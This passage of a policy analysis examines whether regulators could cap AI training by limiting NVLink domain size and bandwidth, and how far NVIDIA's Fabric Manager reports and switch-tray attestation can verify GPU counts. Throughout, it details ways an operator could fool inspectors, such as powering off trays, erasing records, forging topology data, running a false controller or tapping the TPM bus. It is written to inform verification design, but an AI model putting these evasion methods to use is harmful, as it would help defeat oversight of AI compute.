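| Low-communication training, estimated | 13 MB/s |
| Scher and Thiergart's limit, 1 Mb/s | 125 KB/s |
| Reading text with a finished model | 85 KB/s |

If the estimate is right, the bureau's example would not work, because 1 GB/s is more than 70 times what low-communication training needs. The draft treaty's bandwidth test is also too generous, though the treaty would still cover chips that are in the same place or work together. By the same method, a GB200 NVL72 would need about 150 Mb/s to train a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B with other racks, which a home internet connection can provide.

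The estimate is rough because nobody in these tests combined the two methods at this scale, and the savings may not multiply. Practical evidence has grown since 2024. Ansari reported in April 2026 that startups had trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, and the record may be higher by now. A 10-billion-parameter model is about a fortieth the size of Llama 3.1 405B, so this does not prove that the largest models can be trained this way, but it makes any limit near 1 GB/s look unsafe.

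The much lower limit of 1 Mb/s is harder to get around. An operator might try dividing the model's layers among pods, so that each pod passes on its intermediate results instead of corrections. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a pod could then send results for 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 with hundredfold compression, while Llama's training run processed 2.6 million per second.

At such a low limit, loading the Llama model into a pod would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing full speed for a short time, perhaps every 48 hours. An operator could use that time to exchange corrections, but the pods would have run nearly 28,000 training steps since the last exchange. The DiLoCo test used only 500, so the model would probably learn poorly.

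Physical cheating may be a greater danger. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few compromised devices could carry averaged corrections between pods, so an operator would not have to tamper with every chip. A hidden radio as fast as a 5G phone might be enough, so Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each pod in metal to block radio signals.

Another weakness is that limits on bandwidth between pods would do little to slow the text generation that some training relies on. In reinforcement learning, now a standard part of training leading models, the model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the better ones. A developer may use most of the computing power to generate these attempts and only a little to adjust the parameters afterward.

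Domain size matters once the outside links are slow. In DiLoCo, each pod has to hold the whole model and the extra data that training requires, commonly about 16 bytes per parameter in total. At that rate, the 20.7 terabytes of GPU memory in a Vera Rubin NVL72 could hold about 1.3 trillion parameters, and a domain of eight Rubin GPUs could hold 144 billion. Both figures would be lower in practice because training also needs working memory. A regulator who restricted the outside links could therefore use domain size to limit how large a model low-communication training can produce. Without that restriction, an operator could spread each copy of the model over several domains.

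### Running very large models

A regulator that cannot prevent the training of a very large model might still want to limit inference, the running of the finished model. The GPUs running the model must together hold all its parameters in memory. If they split the work within each layer, they must also exchange results many times per token, and a slow link delays all of them. It seems, then, that a model too large for one domain will run slowly or not at all.

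At 16 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 GB, more than the 640 GB of memory in a server with eight H100s. Scher and Thiergart suggest that pods of four chips could show that an operator is not running such models efficiently. They estimate that some of the best models of 2024 needed about ten chips and ran more efficiently on larger pods, perhaps of around 128, though they note that there is little public data on large inference clusters.

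NVIDIA has advertised the GB200 NVL72 as up to 30 times faster at inference than the same number of H100s. Only part of that speedup comes from the larger domain, because the newer GPUs are also individually faster and can use a more compact number format.

A limit on the number of chips allows more memory over time because the memory of each chip keeps growing. Four H100s have 320 GB between them, while four Rubin GPUs have 1,152 GB, enough for Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits per parameter. Developers can also compress a finished model. At 4 bits per parameter, the same model takes up about 203 GB and fits in the memory of a single Rubin GPU. A limit on total memory would remain useful for longer, and the draft treaty has a memory threshold of 1,280 GB.

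A larger model can also run across several domains if each one handles some of the layers. Each domain then has to pass on only one set of intermediate results per token, about 33 KB for Llama 3.1 405B. A single Rubin GPU's scale-out connection could carry more than six million of these sets per second. The extra hops add some delay but do not prevent the model from running. A 1 Mb/s connection between pods would support only about four tokens per second for all users combined, which would make the service nearly useless.

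A domain limit without a bandwidth limit would mainly make very large models slower and more expensive to run. That might help a regulator worried about one exceptionally large model. It would not constrain an operator running thousands of copies of a smaller model, since each copy could have its own domain. To address that case, the regulator would need to know the total number of chips.

### Interconnect in export rules and other law

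US export controls have used interconnect before. The chip rules of October 2022 took account of a chip's interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. NVIDIA kept selling to China by offering the A800, a version of its A100 with slower links. According to *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the October 2023 rules dropped interconnect bandwidth and used computing performance and a new measure, performance density, which relates performance to chip area. The new measure was meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips. Both versions applied to individual chips and did not limit how many a buyer could connect. The bureau's example of 256 accelerators appeared in the 2023 document only in a request for comments.

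President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, came closer to regulating cluster size. As Ansari recounts, it imposed reporting requirements on cloud providers with clusters above $10^{20}$ operations per second and 100 Gbit/s of networking. Reaching that speed in BF16 would take 556 GB200 NVL72 racks running at their peak, or about 40,000 GPUs. This generation of NVLink allows at most 576 GPUs in a domain, so no single domain could have come near the threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

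In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials review export license applications for advanced chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) discusses the opening of NVIDIA H200 sales to China. It estimates that the H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20, previously the best NVIDIA chip that Chinese companies could legally buy. The H200 is also better than China's own leading chips for networking large clusters, so the change gave Chinese buyers better interconnect as well as more computing power.

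It is unclear whether any US export rule or bill from late 2026 uses interconnect or domain size. Among the proposals, the draft treaty has an explicit bandwidth test, but it would apply to a full NVL72 rack even if the owner unplugged every NVLink cable.

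## What the fabric manager knows about the domain

A rule about installed GPUs needs a way to count them. Fabric Manager already comes close to counting them, because it must find a GPU before it can set up a route to it. On a working rack, it has a current list of the GPUs, the switch chips and the links between them. But the list can omit installed GPUs that are switched off, and the rack's owner controls the software that maintains the list.

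### Three services and where they run

In Blackwell systems, the NVLink subnet manager fills in the switch chips' routing tables. Fabric Manager sets up the GPUs' side of the routes, handles partitions and monitors the links. NVIDIA (2019) describes this split in its guide to Fabric Manager for single servers, last revised in September 2026. With older switch chips, Fabric Manager also filled in the routing tables.

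The third part of the control plane, the NMX-Controller, manages the other two. According to NVIDIA's *Changes and New Features History*, it starts them in the right order, passes them their settings, stores their data and restarts them if they fail. Administrators send it requests through gRPC, a common way for one program to call functions in another over a network, or by typing commands on a switch tray.

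In NVIDIA's eight-GPU HGX servers, Fabric Manager and the subnet manager run on the server itself, either as a background service of its operating system or in a service virtual machine, which the owner sets up with the privileges to manage the switches for other virtual machines. Anyone with administrator rights there can stop them with one command. The software matters less for counting GPUs in these servers. On the current Blackwell boards, each GPU has nine links to each of two switch chips, and NVIDIA does not support NVLink between two boards, so an inspector who knows the model knows that the domain has at most eight GPUs.

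In an NVL72 rack, the control plane usually runs on a switch tray. Each switch tray has a CPU and an operating system called NVOS, which can run the NMX-Controller on that CPU, according to NVIDIA's *Cluster Management*. Only one of the nine trays needs to run it. NVIDIA calls this tray the leader, and it is typically the first switch tray in the rack. The services are off until an administrator turns them on, as NVIDIA's *Cluster Control* (2026) notes.

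NVIDIA's *NMX-Controller (NMX-C) Documentation v1.3.0* also allows the controller to run on a separate head node connected to the NVLink network. In that case, an inspector who checked the software on all nine switch trays could miss the program that configures the domain.

### From power-on to a working domain

When an administrator turns on the control plane, Fabric Manager first waits for three settings. NVIDIA's *gRPC API*, the manual for the controller's functions, lists them as an identifier for the domain, the layout of the hardware, and a table that numbers each chassis. Fabric Manager waits indefinitely for the identifier and the layout, but assigns the chassis numbers itself if the table doesn't arrive in time.

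The owner chooses the layout for the GB200 from five options: two with 36 GPUs in one chassis, one with 72 in one chassis, and two with 72 in two chassis. This choice sets the expected number of GPUs before Fabric Manager has found any.

Fabric Manager then looks for the switches and GPUs. It reads each chassis's 13-character serial number from a memory chip on the cable cartridge and compares the number of chassis it finds with the number in the layout. If the two counts differ, it reports an error and stops. The administrator has to correct the settings and restart the controller.

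In a two-rack domain, Fabric Manager also checks that each trunk cable connects trays in the same position. Sockets 1 to 9 on one tray must connect to sockets 1 to 9 on the other, and likewise for 10 to 18. If the cabling breaks these rules, Fabric Manager marks every partition as unhealthy and blocks changes to them until the cables are right, so it would be hard to use a miswired domain without noticing.

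Next, the subnet manager assigns the devices local identifiers, which are numeric addresses meaningful only within this network, and works out the routes through the switches. Fabric Manager programs the GPUs so that a request for another GPU's memory can reach only members of the same partition. The control plane then enters the "configured" state and accepts requests to manage partitions.

If the default partition is on, Fabric Manager adds each GPU it discovers to that partition. By default it tracks these GPUs by GPU identifier, and when it does, it stops adding new ones automatically after any request to create, change or delete a partition. The four GPUs in a compute tray inserted after that belong to no partition. They appear in the GPU list with partition number zero, but an inspector who added up the partition sizes would miss them. A default partition defined by location doesn't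 have this problem, because it already covers every slot.

### A request to change a partition

To give 36 GPUs to one customer, for example, an administrator sends a CreatePartition request with a list of GPU identifiers or locations. Fabric Manager rejects the request if any of the GPUs is already in another partition, or if another partition has the same name or number. Otherwise it sets up the partition and its routes. NVIDIA recommends resetting each added GPU afterward to clear its memory and any routes left from an earlier partition.

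If Fabric Manager crashes while creating a partition or adding GPUs, it undoes the change when it restarts, but if it was deleting a partition or removing GPUs, it finishes the change. It can also crash after completing a change but before confirming it. In all these cases, the administrator gets the same timeout message and has to query the current partitions to learn the result. A log of requests would therefore not reliably show what the partitions were.

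An inspector would also need the manual for the exact software version in the rack, because NVIDIA's documents describe different behavior. The partition guide says an administrator can create a partition with no GPUs, but according to the gRPC manual, the same request returns an error.

### What the software can report

Any program with access to the controller can ask for detailed reports on the domain. These are the most useful calls for an inspector:

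| Call | Main contents of the reply |
|---|---|
| GetDomainProperties | The most compute trays, GPUs per tray, switch chips, links and partitions to expect |
| GetDomainStateInfo | The state of the control plane, with the reason for any configuration error |
| GetGpuInfoList | Each GPU's identifier, chassis, slot, health and partition |
| GetPartitionInfoList | Each partition's size, members, type and health |
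| GetTopologyInfo | Every GPU and switch chip, every port, and the device and port at the other end of its link |
| GetConnInfoList | Links the software expects, finds, or finds unexpectedly, and when it last updated the list |

GetDomainProperties returns the design maximum. NVIDIA describes its numbers as the resources expected in the domain, so they depend on the layout the owner chose rather than on what the software has found.

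Another call, GetComputeNodeInfoList, returns a number of GPUs for each compute tray, but according to NVIDIA this number always equals the maximum per tray. A tray with three of its four GPUs missing from the network would still be listed with four.

The number of healthy GPUs comes from GetGpuInfoList, and the partition sizes come from GetPartitionInfoList. None of these calls gives the job size, because the job scheduler decides which GPUs a program uses.

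No call reliably returns the number of installed GPUs. Fabric Manager finds GPUs over NVLink, so it can't detect a tray that has no power. If the tray has been off since the control plane first started, its GPUs have an identifier of zero and unknown health, like an empty slot. If the tray was on earlier, its GPUs stay on their partition's list without NVLink, as they do when a technician removes a tray.

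An owner could use this to hide GPUs without changing the software. Before an inspection, the owner could turn off two compute trays and erase the saved records, reducing the GPU count from 72 to 64. The trays could be back on an hour later. A remote inspector would not see the two trays, though someone standing in front of the rack would.

### The wiring map and the chassis check

GetTopologyInfo is the most detailed of the calls. For every port, it gives the identifier of the connected device and the port number on that device. Each of the 1,296 links in a full NVL72 should therefore appear twice, once under the GPU and once under the switch chip. An inspector could check that the two entries match and that each of the 18 switch chips connects to the same 72 GPUs.

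These checks would catch a careless mistake and perhaps a clumsy forgery, but not a careful forgery. To hide eight GPUs, a forger would delete their 144 links from both sides of the map. That would leave 1,152 links and eight unused ports on every switch chip, the same map that a genuine rack with two empty slots would have.

The error for an additional chassis is the closest thing the fabric manager has to an alarm for an oversized domain. If an owner declared a one-chassis layout and then joined a second rack to the first with NVLink, the software should report this error the next time it started. The owner could avoid the error by declaring a two-chassis layout, but the declared layout would then include the second rack.

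None of the five layouts has more than 72 GPUs. If the owner can only choose from this list, an unmodified copy of the software probably couldn't run a larger GB200 domain. Proof that a rack was running this exact version would then be enough to set an upper limit on the domain's size, without relying on the reported count. However, NVIDIA's error messages refer to a topology file, and an owner who could write a new one might get around the limit.

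The chassis serial number is weaker evidence than it seems. It is stored in an EEPROM, a type of memory that can be rewritten unless the maker protects it, and it reaches the inspector as unsigned plain text. The shorter chassis number is only a label that an administrator can change with a command. The factory-set GPU identifiers are more useful for telling racks apart.

### Counters that disagree

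Software called NetQ NVLink collects totals from many racks, so that an owner doesn't have to query each one. NVIDIA's *NVLink Management Software (NMX + NetQ)* gives the example with seven racks and 492 GPUs that helped to confirm the wiring of the NVL72. Several of its other totals are hard to reconcile:

- All seven domains count as healthy, although 54 switch chips have at least one link missing.
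- The total number of compute trays is 126, and the number with all their GPUs in partitions is also 126, yet 54 trays count as free.
- Only one GPU has no NVLink, but one tray counts as unhealthy, a rating that should apply only when all of its GPUs have failed.
- The number of ports is 15,552. That is exactly right for six full racks, counting GPUs and switch chips, but seven racks with 492 GPUs should have 17,928.

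NVIDIA doesn't explain the differences. The totals may come from different times, or NVIDIA may have edited them for the manual. If an owner sent these figures to a regulator, the regulator would have good reason to ask about them, though the explanation could easily be innocent. The regulator would do better to collect the lists of individual GPUs and ports and add them up itself.

### What a customer can see

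The administrator's view covers the whole domain, while a tenant's is much narrower. "Tenant" is NVIDIA's term for a user or job scheduler that runs work on the GPUs. Tenants use nvidia-smi, a standard tool that runs on the compute tray and reports on the GPUs there.

For each GPU, the tool shows the chassis serial number, the slot and the state of its 18 links. It also shows the ClusterUUID, which identifies the NVLink domain, and the CliqueId, which is the partition number. Both values come from the control plane. Two GPUs with the same ClusterUUID should be in the same domain, and if their CliqueIds also match, they should be able to communicate over NVLink.

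A customer with 32 GPUs on eight compute trays could use these values to confirm that all 32 share a partition, but would learn nothing about the other 40 GPUs in the rack. A regulator could ask every customer in a domain to report its GPUs, but the total would only be a minimum for the domain's size because idle GPUs have no customer to report them.

An inspector with access to all 18 compute trays could also run the tool on each of them to get a second list of GPUs to compare with the one from the leader switch tray. To hide a GPU, the owner would have to falsify both lists consistently.

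The second list is only partly independent. Someone supplies the domain identifier as one of the settings that Fabric Manager waits for at startup, so it is not a property of the hardware. If an owner gave two separate racks the same identifier, their GPUs would appear to share a domain. The values can also be out of date. After an administrator removes a GPU from a partition, the tool can keep reporting success until someone resets the GPU.

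### What survives a restart

If Fabric Manager crashes on an NVL72, programs using NVLink can keep running because the routes are already in the GPUs and switches. The NMX-Controller restarts Fabric Manager, which restores the partitions from its saved data, including each partition's number, members and health.

Restarting the leader switch tray is more disruptive because it stops traffic through that tray, which makes running jobs fail. The saved partitions survive. According to NVIDIA, even stopping the service in an HGX server loses the state of the NVLink network, and every GPU in it then needs a reset before it can recover.

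Fabric Manager saves its data for an NVL72 on the switch tray where it runs. According to the July 2025 version of NVIDIA's guide, a copy of Fabric Manager that starts on a different tray cannot use that data. An owner who moved the control plane from the first switch tray to the second would leave the old record behind, and could then remove the first tray from the rack.

There are simpler ways to erase the record. The FABRIC_MODE_RESTART setting makes Fabric Manager delete its saved data the next time it starts. An administrator can also restore the factory settings with a command that has an option to skip the confirmation, or delete saved topology files with another command. NVIDIA's *SDN Commands* documents both. If the default partition is on, the rack then comes back with all its GPUs in one partition and no sign of how the owner had divided it.

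An erased record wouldn't prove that the owner had something to hide, because NVIDIA recommends a factory reset when the controller's database becomes corrupted.

### Whether a history exists

Even an unerased record mostly describes the domain's current state. When a technician replaces a compute tray, Fabric Manager replaces the old tray's details with the new one's. An inspector who wants to know whether a domain had 72 GPUs last month needs a history, which the control plane's database is not designed to provide.

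The switch tray's operating system keeps some history. NVIDIA's *Configuration Management* says that every configuration change creates a numbered revision, which an administrator can compare with others or restore. These revisions cover the tray's settings, but it isn't clear that they also cover partition changes, which administrators make with a different type of command.

A program outside the rack could build its own history by subscribing to the controller's notifications. The controller sends these when a partition changes or when it finds a change in the hardware. A notification about a partition gives the partition's number but not its new members, so the program has to request those separately. If the owner changed the partition twice in quick succession, the program might get only the second version.

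The best existing source of history is probably NMX-Telemetry, a service that runs beside the controller on the leader switch tray. According to NVIDIA's *Collected Data*, the service gathers data including measurements from the NVLink network, status messages from the switch trays and system logs. The measurements include port counters for individual GPUs and switches. NVIDIA's *NMX Telemetry (NMX-T) Documentation v1.2.3* says the service can stream the data to an on-site or cloud database.

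These counters could help check an owner's account of past work. For example, if a developer declares a training run on 48 of a domain's 72 GPUs and claims the other 24 were idle, heavy traffic on the ports of those 24 would contradict the claim. Low traffic would be weaker evidence that they were idle, since a GPU can work alone for a long time without using NVLink.

How long the data lasts and whether it is complete depend on whoever runs the database, normally the owner. The owner could delete a week of records or turn off the service before making a change. A regulator could instead have the data streamed to its own database from the start. The owner then couldn't alter a record after sending it, and any interruption would leave a visible gap, but the owner could still send false data.

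### Encrypted connections and signed evidence

NVIDIA offers three modes for the controller's connections: no encryption, TLS and mutual TLS. TLS, which also protects most websites, encrypts the messages and lets the client check the server's certificate. In mutual TLS, each side checks the other's certificate.

Some owners will not use these modes. The sample output in NVIDIA's *Cluster Manager Commands* shows encryption turned off for the telemetry service, and NVIDIA's sample settings for collecting totals from NetQ do not check the server's certificate. These are only examples from manuals, and a regulator could easily require encryption.

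The more basic difficulty is that TLS was built to protect the owner from intruders, so it doesn't protect an inspector from the owner. The customer supplies the certificates, according to the title of NVIDIA's guide to managing them. A valid certificate shows that the inspector has reached a machine the owner approved, but the owner could approve one that reports false information.

TLS also doesn't let the inspector prove to anyone else what a device said. Once the connection is open, both sides protect messages with the same secret keys. The inspector could have used those keys to forge a saved reply, so a third party can't tell who wrote it. This would be a serious weakness under a treaty, where one country's inspectors may need to convince other governments. A device's signature doesn't have this weakness, because anyone can check it.

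None of the replies in the controller's manual has such a signature or a nonce. Every reply begins with a domain identifier, a controller identifier, the controller's version and a code for success or failure. Telemetry messages have a timestamp, but none of the seven fields in NVIDIA's *NMX Telemetry (NMX-T) Documentation* is a signature, and the owner could change the timestamp along with the rest of the message.

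A competent programmer could probably build a false controller in a few days. NVIDIA supplies a file that defines the format of every request and reply, so that customers can write programs that communicate with the controller. Standard tools can use the same file to generate the outline of a program that sends the replies. The false controller could report a plausible version number and 64 GPUs while the real one kept running the domain with all 72.

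A report from an unmodified copy of Fabric Manager is still good evidence about every GPU that is switched on, because the software needs an accurate map to do its job. A company that files routine reports with a regulator would have to forge them to hide GPUs in use, and would risk exposure by a whistleblower or a mismatch with sales records. The reports may therefore be enough for a domestic reporting rule, but they are much less reassuring when the owner is a government, or a company that a government is helping to cheat.

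An inspector on site could plug a laptop directly into the leader switch tray's management port. That would rule out a false controller elsewhere on the network, but the owner could have installed one on the tray itself. To rule that out, the inspector would need evidence from the tray's hardware about what software the tray is running.

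## What a switch tray can sign

A GB200 switch tray can sign evidence about its firmware and the first stages of its operating system. NVIDIA does not document any signed evidence about Fabric Manager, which starts later, or about the GPUs at the other end of the cables. An inspector can therefore learn a lot about the tray's condition but very little about the domain's size.

### Six signing parts

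NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* describes six parts of the tray that have their own signing keys. Five are external roots of trust, security chips that are separate from the components they protect. Each protects one of these:

- the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer for managing the tray remotely
- the FPGA, a chip that loads the layout of its own circuits from a file
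- the boot firmware of the tray's CPU
- the first NVSwitch chip
- the second NVSwitch chip

The sixth part is a trusted platform module (TPM), a standard security chip that most PCs also have. It records how the operating system started.

NVIDIA provides each key with a certificate chain that ends at an NVIDIA root. According to NVIDIA's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2026), the external roots of trust do not support attestation certificates from anyone else.

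A rack with nine switch trays has 45 external roots of trust and nine TPMs, so an inspector would need 54 signed replies for complete evidence about the switches.

### One request, step by step

An inspector who wants evidence about the first NVSwitch chip in a tray sends a request through the BMC, which accepts commands in Redfish, a standard language for managing servers.

1. The inspector logs in to the BMC through its dedicated network port and asks which components can provide evidence. The reply lists the five external roots of trust.
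2. The inspector downloads the certificate chain for the NVSwitch chip's root of trust.
3. The inspector sends a nonce and asks for all the measurements.
4. The BMC passes the request to the root of trust using SPDM, a standard protocol for collecting evidence from the parts of a computer. The root of trust signs its measurements together with the nonce.
5. The inspector waits for the BMC to finish collecting, then downloads the signed measurements.
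6. The inspector checks the signature, the nonce and the certificate chain, and compares the measurements with NVIDIA's reference values.

The inspector can reach the root of trust only through the BMC. A malicious BMC could withhold a reply, but it could not alter one without invalidating the signature. It could also return the first NVSwitch chip's evidence when asked for the second's. The comparison in step 6 would not catch this, because both chips normally run the same firmware and share one set of reference values. The inspector would have to check that the two replies were signed with different keys.

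Administrators can also request the same evidence through NVOS, the tray's operating system. Someone has to request fresh measurements before there is anything to download, which may explain why a sample reply in NVIDIA's *SPDM Commands* has an empty signed-data field. The nonce is optional on this route, but if the administrator omits it, the BMC generates one and the inspector cannot tell whether the evidence is new.

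### What the roots of trust measure

Each external root of trust returns 64 numbered measurements, which NVIDIA's *eRoT Measurements* lists. NVIDIA supplies reference values for 28 of them. Of the rest, 24 are unused, and 12 either differ from device to device or only give background, such as the date of a firmware build.

The 28 entries include hashes of the component's firmware and of the root of trust's own firmware. The root of trust measures both stored copies of each. Other entries cover the fuses that prevent a return to older firmware. One entry records debug tokens, which typically unlock a device so that engineers can examine it. This entry counts every installation, so an owner who removed a token before an inspection should still fail the comparison.

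The 12 without reference values include the serial number of the root of trust and a "tray enumeration ID." NVIDIA does not explain how a tray gets this ID. If the ID gives the tray's position in the rack, it comes closer than anything else in the list to describing the tray's surroundings, but it would not identify the rack or anything connected to it.

A mismatch can have a harmless cause. After a firmware update, the tray takes a few minutes to copy the new version over the old one in the second storage slot. Until it finishes, the two copies differ and the comparison fails. An inspector who gets this result should wait and repeat the request before accusing anyone.

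The reference values come in signed files that match the tray's three firmware packages, as NVIDIA's *SPDM Reference Measurements* explains. Because NVIDIA signs them, an inspector could safely accept a copy from the owner. But a file for an old version with known flaws would also have a valid signature, so the inspector needs an independent list of acceptable versions.

Getting the files without the owner's help may take some effort. NVIDIA runs an online service for reference values, but NVIDIA's *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM)* lists only network adapters and the BlueField-3 data processor as covered networking devices. NVIDIA provides the switch-tray files with its firmware releases. The inspector may also have to write the program that compares the values, since the index of NVIDIA's attestation tools lists no switch-tray verifier.

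### The TPM's separate route

The TPM has a set of registers that work like the one in the network adapter. Its signed reply, called a quote, contains the inspector's nonce and the state of the registers the inspector asks about.

Requests for a quote have to go to NVOS, because the BMC cannot supply one. They can go through two other network ports that connect to the tray's CPU, or an administrator can type a command on the tray. NVOS then saves the quote as a file, which the administrator can send to the inspector with the TPM's certificate.

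NVIDIA's *TPM Commands* allows a nonce of up to 512 bits, but its example uses the number 12. An owner could prepare quotes in advance for every nonce that short, so an inspector should use a long random one. The manual also lists the registers the command accepts as 1 to 30, which is probably a mistake because it would exclude register 0, one of the most useful.

According to NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* (2026), the TPM's four-level certificate chain runs from NVIDIA's root through an intermediate authority and the factory to the key in the tray. Recent versions of NVOS let an owner import its own certificate for the TPM. This could help a company recognize its own trays, but an inspector would have to check that the chain ended at NVIDIA's root, not the owner's.

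The most important registers are 0, which covers the core boot firmware, 4, which covers the boot loaders and the operating system kernel, and 7, which covers the Secure Boot policy. NVIDIA's *TPM Measurements* (2025) lists registers 0 to 7 but gives reference values only for 0 and 7.

Register 7 partly makes up for the missing value for register 4. Secure Boot prevents the tray from starting a boot loader or kernel that isn't signed by an accepted key, and register 7 records the certificates used for this check. If register 7 matches its reference value, the kernel should be signed by an accepted key. Register 7 doesn't show which version the kernel is, but the inspector could install a known version of NVOS on another tray of the same model and compare the register 4 values.

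The documented chain of measurements ends at the kernel. According to NVIDIA's *TPM*, part of the manual for InfiniBand switches that also run NVOS, the boot firmware measures a small program called Shim, Shim measures the GRUB boot loader, and GRUB measures the kernel. NVIDIA does not describe the kernel measuring the programs it starts.

An owner might also attack the TPM physically. The TPM is a separate chip from the CPU and records whatever hashes it receives over the wires between them. Someone who could open the tray might attach a device to those wires and send the hashes of a clean start while the CPU ran something else. This is a known weakness of separate TPMs, so an inspector under a treaty might want to seal the trays.

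### Who has to grant access

The owner controls the accounts for both routes and the networks that lead to them, so an inspector cannot collect evidence without the owner's cooperation. Many owners would be reluctant to give an outsider a login, since an NVOS administrator, for example, can change partitions as well as request evidence.

But the inspector doesn't need a login. The owner can enter the inspector's nonce, run the commands and send back the results, and the signatures will be just as valid as if the inspector had collected them. This is especially useful for a treaty, because a country could supply evidence about its switch trays without letting foreigners into its networks.

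As with the network adapter, the owner could forward the nonce to a genuine tray elsewhere. Doing this for a whole rack would require nine clean trays, because an inspector could easily notice if two trays' signatures came from the same key. An inspector who had recorded the serial numbers on an earlier visit could also detect substitutes.

### Measured and unmeasured state

The table brings the two kinds of evidence together. "Not documented" means that NVIDIA does not list the item in any measurement.

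| State of the tray or domain | Where it appears in signed evidence | Reference value |
|---|---|---|
| BMC firmware | BMC root of trust | Yes |
| FPGA configuration file | FPGA root of trust | Yes |
| CPU boot firmware | CPU root of trust and TPM register 0 | Yes |
| Firmware of each NVSwitch chip | That chip's root of trust | Yes |
| Firmware of the roots of trust | Each root of trust | Yes |
| Secure Boot policy | TPM register 7 | Yes |
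| Boot loaders and kernel | TPM register 4 | No |
| Serial numbers of the roots of trust | Each root of trust | No |
| Fabric Manager program | Not documented | None |
| Fabric Manager settings | Not documented | None |
| NVLink partition table | Not documented | None |
| Routing tables | Not documented | None |
| State of the NVLink ports | Not documented | None |
| Number and identities of attached GPUs | Not documented | None |

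The evidence for the last six rows is stronger for the external roots of trust than for the TPM. NVIDIA names all 64 measurements from the external roots of trust, and none covers a partition, a route or a GPU. For the TPM, the documents describe only registers 0 to 7. A higher register could contain something about Fabric Manager, though NVIDIA gives no sign of it. An inspector with a test tray could find out by changing a setting and requesting all the registers before and after.

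TPM register 5 covers a "partition table," which describes how the tray's storage drive is divided and is unrelated to NVLink partitions.

Partitions and routes would be awkward to measure at startup in any case, because administrators change them while the tray is running. The two may also disagree at times. *SDN*, NVIDIA's guide to these commands, describes an option to add or remove a GPU and recalculate the routes later. Evidence about the partition table alone might therefore not show where traffic can go.

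Suppose an inspector collects evidence from every switch tray in a rack whose 72 GPUs form one partition, and it all matches. The owner then splits the domain into two partitions of 36, and a technician later removes half of the compute trays. If nobody has updated or replaced the switch trays, the inspector can send new nonces and will receive the same firmware measurements as before. The signatures are valid both times, and nothing that NVIDIA documents as part of the evidence would reveal either change.

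### Approved firmware and unsigned reports

A switch tray can't prove enough about its software to make an unsigned GPU count trustworthy. If it could prove that it was running NVIDIA's unmodified software, the count wouldn't need its own signature. It should then be as accurate as NVIDIA designed it to be, and NVIDIA has no obvious reason to help an owner hide GPUs. This reasoning is sound, and much of remote attestation relies on it.

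The proof does not cover Fabric Manager. NVIDIA includes the program in the NVOS installation image, but register 4 covers only the boot loaders and kernel. NVOS may check its other programs in some way that NVIDIA has not described. The controller reports Fabric Manager's version number, but only in NVIDIA's ordinary status output, which is unsigned.

A GPU case shows that such assumptions can mislead. *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, describes how a developer modified part of the GPU driver and loaded it. The developer expected the attestation check to fail because the report had measurements labeled as the driver's, but it passed.

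Even an unmodified Fabric Manager uses settings that the owner supplies. An administrator can copy a settings file from another computer and install it with two commands. NVIDIA does not say how much such a file can change what the program reports, but no documented measurement would show that the owner had installed one.

Flaws in approved software are another problem. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2026) covers flaws fixed in February in the part of NVOS that handles administrators' commands. Vulnerability databases list at least one as a command injection flaw, which lets someone insert extra commands into a request. An owner with limited powers on the tray might use such a flaw to gain more.

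More flaws followed in August, when *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-830)* (2026), from the Canadian government's Cyber Centre, listed further versions of NVOS that needed updates. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026) included the GB300's version among them. Without a reference value for register 4, an inspector could not easily tell from the evidence whether an owner had installed the fixes.

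NVIDIA could plausibly remedy all of these problems by measuring Fabric Manager and its settings, publishing more reference values and fixing flaws promptly. But the evidence and the GPU count would still arrive separately, which is harder to fix. A genuine switch tray could answer the inspector's request for evidence while a false controller on another machine answered the request for the count, and both answers would look right. The controller's encrypted connection doesn't link the two, because NVIDIA's documentation doesn't say that any measurement includes the controller's customer-supplied certificate.

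The tray's signed reply is much stronger evidence for limits built into the measured firmware. If the NVSwitch firmware refused to connect more than 72 GPUs, a valid signature on that firmware would prove the limit without anyone having to trust a count. NVIDIA doesn't document such a limit. The GB200's five layouts are part of Fabric Manager, so the tray's evidence can't show that an owner is restricted to them.

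An inspector on site could get a count that would be hard to fake in software. A technician could install a fresh copy of NVOS while the inspector watched, then restore the factory settings. The reset is necessary because the owner's settings otherwise survive an upgrade, according to NVIDIA's *Persistence and Recovery*. The inspector could then request a quote and query the controller through a cable plugged directly into the tray. This procedure would interrupt all work on the rack, and it would still miss any compute tray that had no power.

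### Vera Rubin switch trays

NVIDIA has published less about the switch trays in the newer Vera Rubin NVL72. An NVOS manual from March 2026 lists a user manual, a technical overview and a firmware guide for them, but NVIDIA gives only their document numbers on its partner portal.

According to the public documents, the switch chip can now sign for itself, which is an important change. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the sixth-generation NVLink switch chip among the devices that support SPDM attestation. The chip's measurements cover the firmware of a "platform security controller," which NVIDIA defines as a security engine embedded in some of its devices. The root of trust therefore appears to be inside the chip that carries the NVLink traffic, rather than beside it as in the GB200. This would make it harder to pair a genuine signature with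 a different switch chip.

The listed measurements still do not include a GPU count. NVIDIA's *NVLink6 ASIC Measurements* has 51 entries, of which 32 are reserved and always return the same value. The other 19 cover firmware, configuration, version numbers, debug tokens and device identifiers. None is described as recording ports, partitions, routes or attached GPUs.

One entry, a hash of the chip's "instance-based hardware configuration," has no reference value. NVIDIA does not define the phrase, which most likely refers to features of the individual chip, such as its fuses. Even if the hash covered the state of the ports, an inspector could not read the number of GPUs from it. The inspector could only guess a configuration, compute its hash and check for a match, which would require NVIDIA to publish the exact format.

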